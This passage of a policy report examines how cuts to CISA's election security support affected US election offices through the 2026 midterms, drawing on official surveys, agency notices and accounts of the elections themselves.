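Tisler was right that tools like Mythos would spread. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best models that anyone can download six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months for slightly earlier models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. By Epoch AI's estimate, a downloadable model would match Mythos in October or November 2026, around the midterms.

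Election offices and specialised election vendors had little chance to use the head start. Whelan, who advises an organisation working on election technology, writes that Anthropic invited no election authority or election technology vendor to join Project Glasswing. Axios reported that CISA did not get initial access to Mythos, although other federal agencies did. Election offices probably still benefited indirectly, since Microsoft, Cisco and other large suppliers took part in Glasswing. The main gap was specialised election software, and Tisler asked Anthropic to consider extending the program to it.

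Others were more alarmed than Tisler. *Securing the Vote Against Autonomous AI*, a newsletter article about Glasswing, urged election officials to hurry to patch their systems before November. Tisler also recommends keeping software up to date, but updates may not always arrive in time. In a test that Epoch AI published in late October, a downloadable Chinese model produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

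AI-assisted attacks did increase that autumn. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. In the United States, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) described numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. On December 5 the FBI dated such campaigns to at least October and listed government and law enforcement among the targets, in the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's required term for AI.)

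None of these agencies identified an election office as a victim. CISA's category of state and local governments could include election offices, and the FBI did not specify which agencies attackers had targeted (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). One election office reported failed attempts to hack its online services on Election Day (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services*), but there is no public evidence that the attackers used AI.

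The agencies mostly agree with Tisler about the nature of the threat. CISA wrote that the new tools do not change attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they target, and it recommended familiar measures such as installing updates promptly and using multifactor authentication. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, also said the risk did not come from AI inventing new ways to attack. The NCSC's tone had sharpened by December 1, when it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

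However, a difference in degree can matter a lot to a small office. CISA says the tools let attackers target more organisations at once. When the Center published its 2023 brief, nearly half of US election offices had at most one full-time employee, and nearly a third had no full-time staff at all. Many of these offices may have been safe partly because they were not worth a skilled attacker's time, and automated attacks that take little time remove that protection. They are also the least able to pay to replace CISA's help, though most local offices were not getting its scans even before the cuts.

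The federal government still issues warnings, such as the CISA and FBI notices, but both came about a month after the midterms. The December notice updates an FBI overview dated November 13, ten days after the vote. Election offices may have received private warnings sooner.

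## Were election officials in fact left exposed?

The Brennan Center has surveyed local election officials twice since the cuts began. Its *Local Election Officials Survey 2025* ran from April 15 to May 17, a few weeks after CISA stopped funding the EI-ISAC. Its *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* ran from January 27 to February 26. Both times the Center emailed invitations to a list it had compiled with the help of the US Vote Foundation, weighted the answers by region and size of jurisdiction, and reported a margin of error of 3 percentage points.

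| | 2025 survey | 2026 survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invitations | 8,491 | 8,760 |
| Answers | 858 | 834 |
| Response rate | 10.1% | 9.5% |
| Satisfied with federal support | about half | 45% |
| Worried about political leaders interfering in their work | 59% | half |
| Threatened, harassed or abused because of the job | 38% | 32% |
| Use AI at work | 8% | 16% |
| Want government guidance on using AI | 40% | 46% |

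In 2025, 60 percent of officials were "very or somewhat concerned" about federal cuts to election security services, and 61 percent were concerned about the cuts at CISA in particular. The Center found that 87 percent thought it very or somewhat important for state and local governments to make up the lost funding. These figures combine strong and mild answers, so they don't show how many officials were seriously worried.

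A year later, 75 percent of officials said their state or local government had provided no additional resources to address the cuts. Norden told House Democrats that only 6 percent thought the state and local response had fully made up for the loss. If both figures come from the same question, about one in five officials had received partial help or weren't sure.

### How much weight the surveys can bear

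In each survey, about nine in ten of the officials invited did not reply. The margin of error accounts for chance, but neither it nor weighting by region and size corrects for the possibility that officials upset about the cuts were more likely to reply. If only 40 percent of those who did not reply in 2025 were concerned, the true figure would be about 42 percent instead of 60. The gap was probably smaller, but the survey can't rule out one that large.

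Between the 2024 and 2026 surveys, fewer election officials reported threats and fewer worried about political interference, so respondents were not alarmed about everything. Satisfaction with federal support fell by about seven points, more than sampling error would explain, while satisfaction with local government rose from 86 to 92 percent, according to the Brennan Center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026). Their complaint was therefore mainly with the federal government, although lawsuits and executive orders on elections may have caused some of their dissatisfaction.

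The 75 percent figure is better evidence than the 60 percent figure because it concerns what governments did rather than how officials felt. Still, a county clerk may not know that the state has bought a service covering the county. An office that never used CISA's services could also truthfully report receiving no replacement, and most local offices had not been getting the agency's scans or assessments.

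The AI results provide little information about the cuts. In 2026, 63 percent of officials were concerned that AI would make their job more difficult or dangerous, and 74 percent had the same concern about false information online. Officials concerned about AI may have been thinking of fake videos, cyberattacks or angry emails. The 46 percent who wanted guidance on AI were asking how to use it in their own offices, not how to protect themselves from attackers. The most common uses in those offices were drafting social media posts and making graphics.

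Officials' level of worry also may not match how well protected their systems are. The 2025 questions about preparedness come closer to measuring exposure. One in seven officials felt "not at all prepared" for a bomb threat, and about one in five felt the same about swatting, in which a caller makes a false report to send armed police to someone's address.

### How states filled part of the gap

In July 2025 the Brennan Center and the R Street Institute published *How States Can Help Local Election Officials Keep 2026, 2028 Elections Safe*, an agenda for states that wanted to make up for the cuts. The two groups asked states to lend local offices the expertise of state agencies, pass laws to protect officials and voting systems, and spend more on local elections.

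Some states already had arrangements like these. Georgia's emergency management agency scans and assesses election offices' computer systems, much as CISA did. Montana, New Jersey and Pennsylvania have working groups that bring several state agencies together on election security. In Florida and Michigan, election officials run tabletop exercises with universities and nonprofits.

The main replacement for the EI-ISAC was paid membership of the MS-ISAC. By early December 2025, about half of the states and 3,000 local organisations had bought some form of membership, according to Governing's *The Feds Cut Funding for Election Cybersecurity. How Will Public Officials Adapt?* Only 500 election offices, about one in twenty, had signed up. More offices than that had access, because a statewide membership covers every government body in the state, and at least 13 states had bought one by April 2026.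 The Center for Internet Security was also still serving offices that hadn't paid, for the time being.

This arrangement is fragile for small offices. Paul Lux, who chairs the EI-ISAC and runs elections in Okaloosa County, Florida, said that finding an extra $1,000 for a membership was "nearly impossible" for some of them. NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled* reports that the MS-ISAC has also lost staff, which limits what members get for their money.

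Congress tried to reverse part of the cut by directing the administration to restore the EI-ISAC's funding. The direction accompanied a spending law dated April 30, so the money could have arrived well before the midterms. In a letter in early September 2026, Padilla and Morelle (2026) wrote that the administration had not followed this direction.

Former federal staff filled some of the gap. People who had worked on elections at CISA helped launch the Election Security Exchange, which sends officials free threat analysis and security advice in plain language. Geoff Hale, whom CISA laid off in 2025, moved to the Center for Democracy and Technology. He told StateScoop that he wanted to help get threat information to election officials so they didn't have to search for it.

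State offices with money could hire private companies. Minnesota expected to spend roughly $250,000 on penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Its secretary of state, Steve Simon, told NOTUS that states had found ways to replace "almost all" of the federal services. But he was speaking for a state government, and few county offices could afford $250,000.

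### What states couldn't buy

Simon made an exception for intelligence briefings, which he said a state can't "just go to a store and buy". Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's Republican secretary of state, told NOTUS that his state had 30 federal threat briefings in 2020 and none in 2026. He was comparing a presidential election year with an unfinished midterm year, but that can hardly explain a drop from 30 to zero. The drop is also hard to reconcile with ODNI's claim that it was briefing people as much as in earlier election years, unless those briefings went to Congress and not to the states.

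The bipartisan National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS) made a similar point in March 2026, saying that states particularly valued the federal government's foreign threat intelligence and its role as a national hub for threat information. By November 1, the channels for warning election officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016, according to a CNN report based on interviews with nearly a dozen election security experts and quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026).

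John Gilligan, who runs the Center for Internet Security, said in late 2025 that the federal government was still sharing threat information with his organisation. Offices that belonged to the MS-ISAC could therefore get some federal intelligence indirectly. Georgia paid the fees, so some of what Raffensperger missed may have reached his state that way.

### Officials who were less worried

Kris Warner, West Virginia's Republican secretary of state, said some of CISA's help had never stopped, including free security reviews of the state's public websites. He accepted that the agency had cut back, but said he saw it "as a resource and not as a service provider". His office had also hired one of CISA's departing election security advisers, who helped fill any gaps. The layoffs helped West Virginia in that respect, but there were only ten regional advisers for states to hire.

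Missouri's Republican secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, told NOTUS he wasn't concerned about the lack of federal support. He said he had "the utmost confidence" in Trump and his administration to handle attacks, although he also said that people try to hack Missouri's election files every day. Warner's account is more useful because he named services his state had received, while Hoskins mostly expressed trust in the administration.

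In September 2026, DHS said it had "consistently supported" CISA's work for election officials. That is not true of the whole period, because CISA paused its election work in February 2025. Later that year, CISA barred its remaining election staff from contacting state election officials, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in O'Neill's *U.S. elections face security test as DHS cuts local cyber support*. ABC News' *40 days to midterms* (2026) reports that several secretaries of state told the Associated Press that live tabletop exercises and penetration tests were not available before the midterms. Warner's website reviews show that general services did continue in some places.

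Opinion divided only partly along party lines. Raffensperger was as clear about the lost briefings as any Democrat, but he also said Georgia was ready to run a secure election. In NPR's *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections* (2026), local officials "across the political spectrum" said they were avoiding sharing security information with the federal government. Matt Crane, a former Republican clerk who runs Colorado's association of local election officials, said he was discouraging such sharing.

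Simon, one of the critics, said that states were far better prepared than in 2016. The disagreement was therefore about how much the loss of federal help mattered to states that had spent a decade improving their own defences.

### The November 2025 elections

The first large test came on November 4, 2025, when New Jersey and Virginia elected governors and New York City elected a mayor. The national situation room was gone because it had run on a DHS platform and CISA had dropped it. The EI-ISAC tried to build a replacement but couldn't afford the software licences. "We have lost the ability to communicate on a national scale," Lux said before the vote.

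The EI-ISAC sent out reports every two hours instead, which kept officials informed but didn't let them exchange information while something was happening. A two-hour delay might have been too long for Maine in 2024, when its cybersecurity director learned of harmful websites through the situation room early enough to block them before anyone could use them against the state's election systems.

CISA had also told California in September 2025 that it was leaving a task force that supported county election offices. State officials and the governor's emergency services office did what they could to make up for its absence, according to OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025).

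That month, Utah's lieutenant governor, Deidre Henderson, warned the public about AI-generated fake election results circulating online. She could correct those herself because states publish the real results. Governing reviewed the elections about four weeks after the vote and described no attack that had succeeded because the situation room was missing. However, far fewer people vote in odd-numbered years, so attackers had less to gain.

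### CISA's return before the midterms

CISA held one of its first broad briefings for state election officials on August 10, 2026, 85 days before the midterms. Landers and Adams report in *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away* that the acting director, Nick Andersen, did most of the talking on the call, which lasted about an hour. He and a colleague promised cybersecurity and physical security assessments to any office that asked. They acknowledged that foreign actors were trying to influence the elections but gave no details. One secretary of state asked about tabletop exercises, penetration tests and intelligence briefings, and some people on the call found the answer noncommittal.

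Others were angrier. One official asked why states should trust an agency whose boss had threatened to prosecute them, and another compared the briefing to "security theater". The critics were Democrats, according to *‘I don’t trust you’* (Nissenbaum, 2026). One participant appreciated the call but said states had already made their own plans to cover what CISA had dropped.

The administration also told congressional staff that CISA would appoint new liaisons to "build trusted relationships" with state and local officials, according to a summary CNN obtained. About eighteen months earlier, CISA had put on leave its regional election advisers, who already had such relationships.

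Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, had promised a public election security plan by mid-August. CISA released it on September 24, after early voting had begun in Minnesota. In the 13-page document, CISA listed its services and warned of software flaws, break-ins to voter registration databases, insider threats and bomb threats. The plan included nothing about specific threats from Russia, Iran or China that year, the information states found hardest to get elsewhere.

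Nevada's Democratic secretary of state, Cisco Aguilar, called the plan a "nice effort" that had come five weeks before the election. He would have preferred federal money for cybersecurity. His complaint about timing is fair, because an office needs weeks to arrange a penetration test and fix what the testers find. Help on election day could still be useful, and Arizona planned to accept it despite its quarrel with CISA, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep*.

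Election officials around the country received more than 100 suspicious letters in October 2026. Letters to officials in Louisiana and Oklahoma contained white powder, according to Votebeat's *More than 100 suspicious letters sent to election officials* (2026). When similar packages arrived in more than a dozen states before the 2024 election, CISA's election team sent offices photographs of the envelopes and handwriting so that staff could recognise them. The FBI publicly confirmed the 2026 letters, but it isn't clear whether anyone sent offices that kind of detail.

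Just before the midterms, The New York Times expected CISA to be "largely absent" on election day, according to Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026). In 2024 the agency ran a war room with state and local officials and briefed reporters every few hours.

### Election day 2026

The midterms on November 3 passed without any publicly known attack that stopped people voting or changed a vote count. A bomb threat briefly forced voters at one Ohio polling place to vote outdoors. Equipment problems in New York and Florida led to unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering with the vote (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*).

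Later that evening DiMolfetta reported the failed attempts to hack an election office's online services. A state office's website for finding ballot drop boxes also had five spikes in traffic. Attackers sometimes flood a site with traffic to knock it offline, but voters looking for a drop box on election day could cause a spike too.

By 9:30 p.m. Eastern time, analysts had received no reports of a foreign influence operation. They probably worked for the election security center that had reported limited threats that afternoon. That center may have been the EI-ISAC, which sent regular updates during the 2025 elections.

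The analysts' finding is weaker than it sounds because people were still voting on the West Coast at 9:30 p.m., and the analysts could count only what others reported to them. Fewer offices were sharing information by then, so some incidents may have gone unreported. Russian videos about Senate candidates had also been circulating for two weeks, so there was some foreign influence on the election even if nobody reported a new operation that day.

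The result looks much like that of 2024, when federal support was still in place. The Center for Internet Security's *2024 General Election Incident Reporting Wrap-up* lists no successful compromise of election systems. The Brennan Center counted at least 227 bomb threats around that election. A far lower total in 2026 would not show that the cuts were harmless, because CISA's role was to spread warnings about such threats and it had little power to prevent them.

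In its work on state policy, the Brennan Center describes resilience as ensuring that attacks don't keep voters from casting ballots or workers from counting and certifying them. The 2026 midterms met that standard, as far as anyone has reported. But a quiet election can't show how officials would have coped with a serious attack in several states at once, when they would have most needed the national network they lost.

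The Brennan Center does not seem to have published an assessment of how the cuts affected election day. The day after the election, its president, Michael Waldman, wrote in *Turning an Election Result into Real Reform* (2026) that "attempts to block the vote failed" and then discussed reforms for Congress and state legislatures. Evidence of a breach could still emerge, as it did after the 2016 election.
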